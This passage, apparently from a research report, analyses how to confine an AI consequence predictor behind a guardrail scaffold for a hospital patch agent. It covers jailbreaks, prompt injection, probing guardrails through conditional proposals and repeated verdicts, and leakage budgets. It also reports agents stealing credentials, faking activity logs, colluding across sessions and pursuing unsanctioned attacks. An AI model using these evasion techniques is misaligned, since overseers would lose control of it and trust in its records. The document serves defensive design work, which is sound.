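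Claude Fable 5 is a useful test case because it had unusually strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government bodies, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the 9 June launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model because it had learned of a way round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

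Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it adds that US government testers also judged the safeguards extremely strong. It trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

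People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker made a separate claim soon after the launch and that the company rejected it. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak scores lower if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. A consequence predictor could supply that expertise. Someone who extracts twenty possible attacks from a jailbroken model could use an open predictor to choose among them, which would make a low-scoring jailbreak considerably more dangerous.

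### How vetted access has worked

Some requests look the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses, which involves much of what a criminal would do. Anthropic points out that the difference lies in who does the work and with what authorisation. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block such work until the company can better limit it to known good users. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

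The government order of June 2026 interrupted this arrangement too. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. When Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* described Mythos 5 as still limited to that group. The episode shows that a provider must know enough about its users to tell them apart before it can restrict only some of them. It provides little evidence about whether vetting keeps attackers out, because the order followed a bypass of the public model.

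Vetting a user also does not control what an AI agent does on that user's behalf. In an incident at AISI, Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software or suppliers that the targets rely on). In October 2026 AISI published an analysis of why the model did this. Any vetting scheme would probably have approved AISI as a user. A predictor that only returns probabilities could not carry out such an attack itself, but a user's agent could act on its answers.

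In biology, the public record contains more proposals than results. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and methods for verifying users. It also favors managed access because it provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tools, which anonymous access does not.

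Research on related controls is discouraging. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) investigated whether built-in barriers could stop AI agents from operating biological design tools for non-experts. The barriers did not work against current agents, largely because several leading language models hid or misrepresented their identity as AI systems. Identity checks at registration have a similar weakness, because the operator may not know who or what uses the account afterwards.

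People who fail vetting may also find another route. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools for themselves. A general consequence predictor would probably be much harder to build than a specialised biological tool, unless a public model already provided most of the capability.

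### Antivirus scanners and DNA screening

Malware authors have long checked their files against antivirus products before releasing them. VirusTotal, a public website, scans an uploaded file with dozens of products at once, but it shares the files with security companies, so an author who uses it risks showing defenders the malware before its release. Private scanners served these authors by promising not to share files. In 2018 a US court sentenced Ruslans Bondars, who helped run a scanner called Scan4You, to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors said one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers.

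These customers paid for little more than a list of which products detected their files, so even simple verdicts can be valuable when users can get them cheaply, repeatedly and in private. This supports removing the query interface. But VirusTotal shows that a public interface can help defenders if attackers use it and someone examines what they submit.

The comparison with antivirus software is weak in two respects. Antivirus products run on customers' computers, so an attacker can install one and test files offline, whereas the owner of a predictor can keep it on their own servers. A malware author also needs the scanner to wrongly pass a harmful file, while someone planning an attack needs the predictor's forecast to be right. The scanner helps the malware author avoid detection but doesn't show whether the malware will achieve its purpose, so the antivirus case is better evidence about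 evading a guardrail than about using a predictor to plan.

DNA-synthesis screening resembles confinement in some ways. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences, such as genes from regulated pathogens. Much of the information about these pathogens is public, but a list that included newly recognised dangers could direct attackers towards them. SecureDNA, a non-profit that provides free screening, uses cryptography to keep its list secret. A company can learn that an order matches a hazard without seeing the list, and SecureDNA does not see the order. The screening method is public. The owner of a confined predictor could likewise publish the design of the pipeline and still refuse to answer questions.

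Customers can still learn something about a secret list by placing orders and seeing which ones a company rejects. But this is slow, and the company may know who they are and ask what the DNA is for.

SecureDNA's secret is easier to protect than a consequence predictor's. SecureDNA searches for matches to particular sequences and their predicted variants without having to work out what each order would do, so cryptography can hide the list of sequences from the companies that use the service. A consequence predictor has to interpret descriptions of actions it has never encountered. Its owner needs a working model to do that, and anyone who can run the model outside the scaffold can ask it anything.

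DNA order screening and confinement also control different things. A DNA company that rejects an order denies the customer the material, although the customer may find another supplier that does not screen. Confinement can deny an attacker a forecast, but an attacker who has broken into the hospital's network can still switch off a server without one and without going through the hospital's agent.

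## How is the pipeline built so that only proposed actions are scored?

The code and machines around the predictor have to restrict its inputs and outputs, because an attacker could get forecasts even without a chat window. No published system appears to combine all the restrictions described here. Most of them are based on reasoning about the threat rather than on experiments, though research on similar guardrails is relevant to several.

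### Who can call the predictor, and with what

The scaffold should be the only program that can call the predictor. It can sign each request with a secret key, and the predictor's server can reject any request without a valid signature. The agent has to run on a separate machine that cannot reach the key, because an agent with the key could ask the predictor anything. Agents have stolen credentials before. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test that the company disclosed in July 2026, used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also exploited a flaw in how an internal service renewed its access tokens, which gave them administrator rights.

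The scaffold also writes the questions from the designers' templates, and the agent supplies only the action. If the agent could change a question's time frame from "within three days" to "within ten minutes", it could learn through repeated proposals how fast a failure would spread.

The designers choose the harms in these templates from a fixed list. An agent that patches hospital servers might need four entries, and none would have to mention toxins. Each new entry lets the guardrail catch another kind of damage, but gives anyone who gets inside the pipeline one more forecast. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phones, uses ten categories of harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents that operate computers, uses a language model to turn safety documents into a structured list of rules. It adds a general rule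 against straying from the task, which can catch harms that nobody listed but leaves more to the model's interpretation.

The predictor should keep no memory between calls. Otherwise an agent could describe an imaginary situation in one proposal and rely on it in the next. LawZero's predictor already works this way, but a guardrail still needs to know what has happened so far. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, so the leak is visible only in the sequence. The paper's guardrail carries a compact summary of the run from step to step. Removing the component that does this raised false alarms on one set of security tasks from 9.8% to 73.7% of safe runs.

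That result shows that history matters, but the predictor doesn't have to store it. The scaffold can keep the history and include it in each call, as SafePred does with up to seven recent steps. This is slower because the predictor has to reread the history on each call. The history should contain only what the scaffold observed, since the agent's account could be false.

The predictor needs no network access or tools to return a probability. A web search could reveal to outsiders what the hospital is about to change, and a retrieved page could contain text planted to lower the estimate. Blocking outgoing connections also makes the weights harder to steal. However, the predictor's only information about the current state of the network comes from the scaffold, so an outdated inventory will produce bad forecasts.

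The scaffold then turns the probabilities into a verdict before anything reaches the agent. DreamGuard similarly returns only PASS, HOLD or BLOCK. Withholding the probabilities makes it harder for the agent to rank plans, although it may learn more from a long series of verdicts.

The scaffold should keep its own record of each proposal, probability, verdict and executed command, because a log that the agent writes is poor evidence. The OpenAI agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. The agent shouldn't be able to read the scaffold's record either, because it contains the probabilities that the verdict leaves out. Lu and Bengio recommend monitoring through a one-way channel that receives copies of the agent's actions and never writes to storage that the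 agent can reach. Even storage meant for another purpose can become a channel, as when the OpenAI agents used a shared package service as a message board.

### How a proposed action can carry a question

These restrictions achieve little if the agent can describe its actions in free text. Suppose someone steering the agent wants to know whether a recipe would produce a toxin. The hospital's templates contain only questions about things like interruptions to clinical services, but the agent can use one of these to get the answer by proposing to switch off the results server if the recipe would work and to do nothing otherwise.

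Suppose an agent proposes to switch off a server only if a certain recipe works. Switching off the server would almost certainly interrupt the service, so the probability of an interruption is close to the probability that the recipe works. The predictor has therefore estimated whether the recipe works while answering only the question that the designers approved. The agent could replace the condition about the recipe with any other statement.

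A coarse verdict doesn't solve the problem either. With a background risk of 1 in 100,000 and the threshold of 2.3 from the earlier examples, the verdict changes once the recipe has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so an attacker learns very little from it. But the agent could arrange for the server to go off only if the recipe would work and a random number between 1 and 5,000 comes up as 1. The verdict would then change once the recipe has about a 45% chance of working, which is far more useful to an attacker.

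The designers can prevent this by replacing free text with a form. To install a patch, the agent would choose a server, a patch from the vendor's catalogue and a starting hour. With 40 servers, 200 patches and 24 hours, the form allows 192,000 proposals, all of which describe maintenance jobs, and it has no field for a condition. The scaffold, rather than the agent, also has to describe the situation, using the hospital's inventory and monitoring data. Otherwise the agent could describe another hospital's network and get forecasts about that.

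Some action formats still allow free text. SeerGuard's phone agents choose from a predefined set of actions, such as tapping, swiping and typing. Typing lets an agent write a question. Code comments, file names and a field for the agent's reasons also allow free text. The scaffold can remove comments and reasons before scoring, but it cannot remove a message that the agent has to send as part of its job.

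The scaffold should also check that the agent could actually carry out the proposal. For a patch, it can confirm that the server exists, that the patch fits the installed software and carries the vendor's signature, and that the agent has permission to install it. If a proposal fails any of these checks, the scaffold returns it without a forecast, which rules out many of the 192,000 combinations. Proposals should also be binding, with the scaffold running an allowed action immediately so that the agent can't collect a verdict and then withdraw the proposal.

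This design limits the agent to actions that the form describes. If a flaw has no patch yet, an engineer might write a temporary workaround, but the agent could not propose one. The designers could add more action types, but each addition would also widen the range of questions that a proposal could be used to ask.

This trade-off is much worse for a coding agent, because its actions are programs, and practically every programming language lets a program act on a condition. Limiting the agent to one project and a few approved commands would help, but it would still write arbitrary text. Confinement is therefore considerably stronger for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job than for one that writes software.

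### What limited answers were first meant to prevent

The idea of restricting an AI to a short list of answers comes from the literature on oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could send at least one message that would eventually lead people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, which in the extreme case contains only yes and no. If the message that would free the oracle is not on the list, the oracle cannot send it.

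The argument was meant to stop an oracle from manipulating the people who read its answers. It does not address readers who want to cause harm. By its standard, "yes" is a safe answer to whether a toxin recipe works, because the word is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle, even though it would tell a poisoner what they want to know. Confinement uses the same short list of answers for a different purpose, which requires restricting the questions as well.

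Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about combined answers applies to both purposes. In their example, a question has 1,024 possible answers, and the designers trust no message longer than five bits. The designers could ask two oracles for half of the answer each, but the two halves might form a dangerous message that neither oracle could have sent alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend verifying and rewarding each partial answer before asking for the next. They also want each oracle's goals to cover only its next answer. That condition, like LawZero's training, guards against a scheming AI but doesn't stop a person from combining several verdicts.

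The same paper proposes a "counterfactual" oracle, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. Occasionally the system hides an answer, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that forecasts of future risks should ideally become self-negating prophecies, because people act on them and prevent the harm.

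A guardrail produces self-negating prophecies whenever it blocks an action, so its mistakes are hard to find. If the scaffold blocks a patch, nobody learns whether the patch would have caused an outage. A hospital could borrow an idea from the counterfactual oracle and test a random sample of blocked patches on a copy of its network. If the copy behaves like the real network, the tests would show roughly how often the predictor raises false alarms.

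### Who should see the explanation?

In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, Scientist AI explains a forecast in a summary, and a person or another AI can then ask it to justify each argument in more depth, much as scientists do in peer review. These follow-up questions are another way to query the predictor, so a confined predictor could give at most one explanation, without taking further questions.

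Even one explanation can help an attacker as well as an honest reader. An engineer who reads that the laboratory's data feed does not reconnect automatically after a restart knows what to fix before installing the patch, but an attacker who reads it can exploit the same weakness.

Showing explanations to nobody is the safest way to keep them secret, but the engineer on duty would then see only a notice that a patch is too risky and couldn't tell a real danger from a mistake. If most notices turned out to be false alarms, the engineer might well start approving flagged patches by habit.

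Several guardrails instead send their explanations to the agent. SafePred names the rule that an action would break, describes what would happen and suggests an alternative. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, tests a guardrail that sends the agent short written feedback so that it can revise its action. Such explanations let the agent find another way to finish the job.

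To test this benefit, Chen and colleagues removed the written risk guidance from SafePred on 44 tasks with delayed risks, and the agent completed 7 of them. Other figures in the paper imply that it completed 11, or 25%, with the guidance, so the guidance helped with about four tasks. The paper gives this completion rate as 35%, but that is its result for all 100 tasks in the benchmark. The agent complied with the safety rules in all 44 tasks with or without the guidance.

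A second experiment also suggests that explanations help the agent complete tasks more than they improve its safety. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the predictor's feedback with irrelevant text for one agent model. The agent's score for following safety rules rose by 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. They also found a case where an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as a reason to proceed without further checks.

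Evidence from only two small experiments suggests that the main drawback of withholding explanations from the agent would be less completed work. Showing them only to reviewers is therefore the best compromise for a hospital. The engineer can read why the scaffold escalated a patch and choose an alternative from the form, while the agent sees only the verdict. However, this makes the engineer an insider who sees some forecasts.

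### What existing predictive guardrails achieve

SafePred, SeerGuard and DreamGuard are research prototypes that try to predict the effects of an action before the agent takes it. Their developers built them to make agents safer, not to keep forecasts from users. SafePred's code is public, for example, and its threat model assumes that the agent is not malicious.

| Guardrail | Tested by | Danger caught | False alarms | Time per check | Who can query it |
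|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Chen and colleagues | Not reported (90.6% of steps labelled correctly) | 4.5% of safe steps | Not reported | Anyone who runs the public code with a suitable model |
| SafePred | Lin and colleagues | 15–38% of unsafe runs | 1–44% of safe runs | 7–19 seconds | As above |
| DreamGuard | Lin and colleagues | 74–96% of unsafe runs | 4–29% of safe runs | 0.02–0.03 seconds | Whoever operates it |
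| SeerGuard | Yu and colleagues | 79% of unsafe runs | About 40% of safe runs | 1.7 seconds | Whoever operates it |

The two sets of results for SafePred are not directly comparable, because one counts single steps and the other counts whole runs on different tasks. Still, the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about developers' tests of their own systems, including Lin and colleagues' results for DreamGuard. Accuracy can also be misleading when most steps are safe, since a guardrail that misses many dangerous steps may still label most steps correctly. In Chen and colleagues' own test, a classifier that makes no forecasts came close to SafePred, with 89.4% accuracy and a lower false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

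DreamGuard did best on the benchmark that supplied its training data. It raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs there, but judging by the published percentages, the test seems to have had only 27 safe runs, so this would be a single false alarm. On the other three benchmarks, the rate was between 10% and 29%.

The 40% figure for SeerGuard follows from its published precision and recall on 102 safe and 102 unsafe phone tasks. Yu and colleagues also tested it with working agents. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, their scores imply that SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks the agent completed from 37% to 13%. It also raised the share of low-risk tasks that ended in a refusal from 1% to 22%.

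If the hospital's agent proposed 200 harmless jobs a month, a 4% false-alarm rate would send about eight of them to an engineer, and a 40% rate would send 80. Delay matters less to the hospital, since a patch at two in the morning can wait 20 seconds. But a coding agent that takes 300 steps would spend 40 minutes waiting if each check took eight seconds. SafePred roughly tripled the average running time compared with an unguarded agent. It also used 86% more tokens, the units of text for which AI companies usually charge, so checks cost money too.

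Zhao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for confinement. They ran four agent models with no forecasts, with a predictor that the agent could query when it chose, and with a gate that checked every eligible action and every revision. On office-style computer tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four models by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, while the optional predictor raised two models' scores and lowered the other two. At least in this test, denying the agent free access to forecasts did not make it less safe.

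However, the gate used about six times as many tokens as an unguarded agent on the computer tasks and three times as many on simulated household tasks. One model's completion score fell by 8.4 points on the computer tasks. Only one of the four models verifiably completed a larger share of the household tasks safely with the gate. The predictors also tended to miss more risks when they had to look several steps ahead, which is a problem for any template that asks about the next three days.

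None of these tests shows that a predictor can tell a 1 in 100,000 risk from a 1 in 1,000 risk, as the hospital's threshold rule requires. A few hundred runs are far too few to measure such rare events. The prototypes show that a scaffold can check actions in advance and return a short verdict, but the reliable probabilities in the hospital example are still hypothetical.

DreamGuard suggests another way to limit questions. Its predictor is a small network that outputs two risk scores and cannot answer questions in words. An attacker with a copy could rank actions by their scores but could not ask how soon staff would notice an outage. However, to cover a new harm, its designers would have to label examples and retrain the network rather than simply write a new question.

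### A specification for the hospital's patch agent

A hospital could combine these choices as follows. The thresholds and numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Caller | One scaffold on its own machine, with a key that the agent cannot reach |
| Actions | Install a patch, install it on a spare server and switch over, undo a patch, or restart a service |
| Details of the action | Server, patch and starting hour, all chosen from lists |
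| Situation | The scaffold's inventory, monitoring data and record of recent changes |
| Check before scoring | The server exists, the patch fits and has a valid signature, and the agent has permission |
| Harms | Interruption of an essential clinical service, loss of patient data, a new security weakness, or loss of a working backup, each within three days |
| Predictor | No memory, network access or tools |
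| Allow | Every excess is below 2.3 and every harm has a probability below 1 in 100 if the change goes ahead |
| Block | Any excess is 6 or more |
| Escalate | Everything else |
| Reply to the agent | One word, always 30 seconds after the proposal |
| Explanation | One page to the engineer on duty, for escalated proposals only |
| Records | Written by the scaffold to storage that the agent can neither read nor change |

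The fixed delay prevents the agent from learning anything from how long the scoring took. Because of the limit of 1 in 100, the patch for the already failing server would now go to an engineer. The hospital under attack could still install its patch without waiting for an engineer, because the patch would lower the risk of an interruption to 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the agent proposes to patch the results server at two in the morning. The proposal passes the initial check, and the scaffold sends the predictor eight questions, two for each harm. The excess for an interruption is 4.6, as before, so the scaffold escalates the proposal and explains to the engineer that the laboratory's data feed may not reconnect after the restart.

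The engineer chooses the option to patch a spare server first and then switch over. The agent submits this as a new proposal, and the scaffold scores it from the beginning. The excess for an interruption falls to 0.7, and the other three harms are also below their limits. The scaffold allows the change, runs it and records the commands. If the vendor had not released a patch, the form would have offered no way to fix the flaw, and the engineer would have had to write a workaround without a forecast of what it might break.

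## Can the monitored agent, or someone steering it, use the verdicts to plan?

The hospital's agent had no query interface, but it in effect queried the predictor twice by proposing two ways of installing the patch, one after the other, and it learned something from each verdict. Any agent that can propose an action, see the verdict and propose again can do the same, and so can anyone who influences what it proposes. Designers can limit how much is learned this way, but they cannot prevent it entirely as long as the agent finds out whether its actions went ahead.

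### Who might use the verdicts

An agent might use the verdicts for an aim of its own. Even an agent that is only trying to finish its task benefits from knowing which shortcuts the guardrail allows. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's check on its coding agent, Codex. A second AI agent approves or rejects actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. They warn that an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat the approval step as one more obstacle.

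Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar check on another coding agent. It distinguishes overeager agents, which exceed their instructions while trying to help, from agents that pursue their own goals, and says Anthropic does not currently see the second kind in practice. Either kind usually loses what it learned from the verdicts when its session ends, unless it can save notes or communicate with other agents.

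An outsider might instead hijack the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a vendor's release notes. The hijacked agent could make whatever proposals the attacker wants, but the attacker also has to learn the verdicts. This is easy if the agent can send email. If it can only fill in a maintenance form, the attacker has to infer the verdicts from effects visible outside, such as the hospital's public website going offline for a restart. If the attacker can't learn the verdicts either way, the hidden text would have to include instructions for the whole search and for what to do with the results.

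Some current agents are hard to hijack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running with Anthropic's check, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running with OpenAI's. The result is weak evidence about Anthropic's check, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without the check. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its check after the tests.

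The hardest case is an ordinary user who directs the agent and watches what the guardrail blocks. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex users can open a list of recently denied actions and approve one for a single retry, which the reviewing agent can still reject. This helps an honest programmer when the reviewer wrongly blocks an action. But if the reviewer were a consequence predictor, the same list would show a malicious user which of their ideas it had rated dangerous.

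Hiding the list would not solve this, because the user would still notice whether the agent had done the job. Users can therefore query the predictor indirectly, whether or not its designers intended this. How much they can learn this way depends on how freely they can dictate the agent's actions and how much of the result they can see.

### How much the verdicts can reveal

Information theory puts an upper limit on what anyone can learn this way. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each verdict has k possible values, n verdicts can form kⁿ different sequences, so they can distinguish at most kⁿ possibilities. The information they carry is therefore at most

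n × log₂(k) bits

An agent that makes 10,000 proposals a day and gets one of three verdicts on each receives at most about 15,850 bits a day. That is about 2 kilobytes, or a page of plain text. If the scaffold returned a 16-bit score, the limit would be 160,000 bits a day. The hospital's agent makes 200 proposals a month, so its three-way verdicts can carry at most 317 bits a month.

Verdicts on ordinary work reveal much less than the limit allows, because most of them are predictable. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which the reviewer approved 713 of 720 actions. That many yes-or-no verdicts could carry 720 bits, but at that approval rate they carry only about 57. A person probing the predictor would get closer to the limit by choosing proposals whose verdicts are harder to guess.

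The agent, or someone steering it, may not need many verdicts to plan. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can single out one plan among a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If each verdict has three possible values, 13 are enough.

To be this efficient, each yes-or-no question has to rule out half of the remaining plans. A proposal to restart one server at one hour tests a single plan, so an attacker who can only make proposals like that might need a million, which would take 100 days at 10,000 a day. Free text makes halving possible because an agent can make its action depend on a statement about half a million plans at once. A form with no field for conditions prevents this.

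A form is weaker protection when an attacker can test the parts of a plan separately. A million plans may be the combinations of just 20 either-or choices, such as which of two servers to restart first. If each choice affects the outcome independently, an attacker could find the better option for every choice with 20 ordinary proposals.

The limit is therefore most reassuring when it is very small. Five bits cannot identify one plan among a million, but a limit of 15,850 bits does not show that a pipeline is safe. The calculation also counts every bit equally, whether it concerns the attacker's plan or something the attacker already knew.

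### What the guardrail blocks and what would work

Someone can learn from the verdicts which actions the guardrail will block without learning whether a plan would work. For example, someone planning to steal medicines from the hospital's pharmacy might want the door log switched off, so they get the agent to propose restarting the server that keeps the log. The verdict depends on whether the restart would interrupt a clinical service or cause one of the other listed harms, so they can't learn from it whether the log would stop recording or whether a guard would notice the theft.

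An attacker can learn from a harm verdict whether a plan would work only if the attacker's success and the listed harm are the same event. For example, the hospital's list includes interruption of an essential clinical service, so someone who wants to cut the wards off from their test results can take a block as a sign that the plan would work.

A block is still a weak signal to an attacker. With a background risk of 1 in 100,000, the hospital's threshold for a block corresponds to a probability of harm of only about 1 in 250. A blocked plan might therefore have a 1% or a 60% chance of working, and the attacker cannot tell which unless they can use free text to shift the threshold.

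The two kinds of knowledge are also useful to different attackers. An agent that wants to cause harm itself looks for a harmful action that the guardrail wrongly allows. Because the hospital's proposals are binding, every successful probe is also a completed action that leaves a record. A user who plans to act elsewhere is more interested in blocks, and can collect them without any action being carried out. The user can then try the blocked action by hand, or at another hospital that has no guardrail. Binding proposals do little to stop this user, so the hospital also has to limit the number of blocks.

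### Agents that studied their own scorer

Agents sometimes work hard to understand an automated check. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, in which an agent exploits a software flaw and retrieves a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

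The two accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days studying this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

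The investigators' account of the motive is probably better, because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. However, the investigators had only six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the others, and the group reached results that a single agent probably could not have. A rule that ends an agent's task after the guardrail blocks it several times would only weakly deter an agent that is willing to fail.

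OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These tasks may have been impossible. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. A guardrail can make a task seem impossible by blocking every way the agent can think of to do it. The hospital's agent should therefore have an approved way to give up, such as reporting that it cannot install the patch.

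The incident does not show that agents will probe a guardrail through its verdicts. The scorer gave the agents no verdicts on individual steps, and OpenAI was running neither its usual cyber safeguards nor its automatic reviewer. The agents were also trying to pass a test, so their behaviour is little evidence of what a malicious user could learn by steering an agent. They did try to mislead the scorer about how they had worked, but by 13 July they had found no general way to do so.

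OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging evidence about detection, but the agents in those records were not responding to the reviewer. If it had been blocking their actions, they might have stopped or studied it as they had studied the scorer.

### Limits on repeated proposals

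Both coding-agent checks limit repeated attempts. Anthropic's check stops the agent and escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's check interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials, so the limit on total denials matters more against a patient attacker.

The companies introduced these limits to stop agents from pushing repeatedly against the check, but they also reduce how much the verdicts can reveal. The table shows the effect for an agent that makes up to 50 proposals, each of which the guardrail either allows or blocks. The last two columns show how often the rule would stop an honest agent that proposes only harmless actions. One uses the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' real use, and the other uses 4%, the lower rate in the earlier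 hospital example. Both assume false alarms are independent.

| When the agent has to stop | Most the verdicts can reveal | Honest runs stopped at 0.4% false alarms | Honest runs stopped at 4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 bits | None | None |
| At the tenth block | 34 bits | Almost none | Almost none |
| At the third block | 14 bits | 0.1% | 32% |
| At the first block | 6 bits | 18% | 87% |

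Stopping a run at the tenth block still gives an attacker more than the 20 bits needed to pick one plan out of a million. Stopping at the third block keeps the total below 20 bits and disrupts honest users very little if false alarms are rare. With a less accurate guardrail, the same rule would interrupt almost a third of honest runs. An accurate predictor therefore allows probing to be limited with less disruption to honest users, even though its verdicts are more useful to an attacker.

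Anthropic rejected the strictest rule, which would end a session whenever an action is blocked, because false alarms would make long tasks impractical. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a task with 300 checked actions would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions include at least one block, and the strictest rule would have cut those sessions short. Instead, the agent learns that its action was blocked and tries another approach.

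A low limit also gives the guardrail fewer chances to let a harmful action through by mistake. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, Anthropic's check missed 17%. If its errors were independent, at least one of three such actions would get through 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 would get through 98% of the time. Similar actions will often get the same verdict, so the real figures for repeated attempts are probably lower.

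The hospital could also cap the number of proposals. Its agent needs about seven a day, so a cap of 20 would rarely interfere with its work and would limit what the three-way verdicts can leak to 32 bits a day. A coding agent may need hundreds of checked actions for a single task, so a cap low enough to limit leakage would make the agent almost useless.

### Withholding the reasons

A written explanation can reveal far more than a verdict. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 3,000-character explanation may contain as much information as 1,900 three-way verdicts. Most of that information will be irrelevant to an attacker, but a single useful sentence could help them more than a long series of blocks.

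Both coding-agent checks nevertheless give the agent reasons for denials. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, and they say the explanation helps. They do not report how often it finds one without an explanation, so the effect of withholding reasons is uncertain. In their snapshot, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without reasons, it would probably have stopped to ask after some of those four as well.

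The reasons a coding agent's reviewer gives for its verdicts are also less sensitive than a confined predictor's would be. OpenAI's reviewer mostly judges whether an action is authorised and safe under a written policy, and OpenAI publishes its default policy, so an explanation that cites it reveals little. A consequence predictor's explanation describes how the hospital's systems would fail, which an attacker may have no other way of learning.

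The hospital could compromise by telling the agent only which of the four listed harms was the main concern. This would add at most two bits of information to each unfavourable verdict. An honest agent could then, for example, look for a way to protect the backup without learning what would have damaged it. But the category would also help someone who wanted to damage the backup, so the hospital might share the category only with agents whose instructions all come from trusted staff.

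### Linking attempts across sessions

A limit on each session does little if an attacker can start more sessions. The rule that stops an agent at its third block allows at most 14 bits per session, so two sessions allow up to 28. If 1,200 agents shared their results, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did, the rule would allow up to about 17,000 bits. Each agent could also avoid looking suspicious by stopping after one or two blocks.

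The scaffold can respond by counting blocks across sessions. It could keep one count for each user and another for each target, such as the results server. The count by target would be harder to evade than the count by user, because opening a new account does not reset it. It can also catch several accounts that have nothing in common except the server they ask about.

Honest staff would sometimes trigger the shared limit. When the results server is failing, several engineers may propose risky repairs in one evening, and the limit could lock them out when the hospital most needs the repairs. The hospital would need a quick way to lift the limit. It would also have to keep a lasting record of who proposed what, and an employee whose agent had been hijacked could fall under suspicion for proposals they never made.

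Preventing agents from sharing files or notes also helps, because it makes it harder for them to combine what they learn. However, it prevents an honest agent from warning others about a patch that has already failed, and it does not stop a human user from writing the results down.

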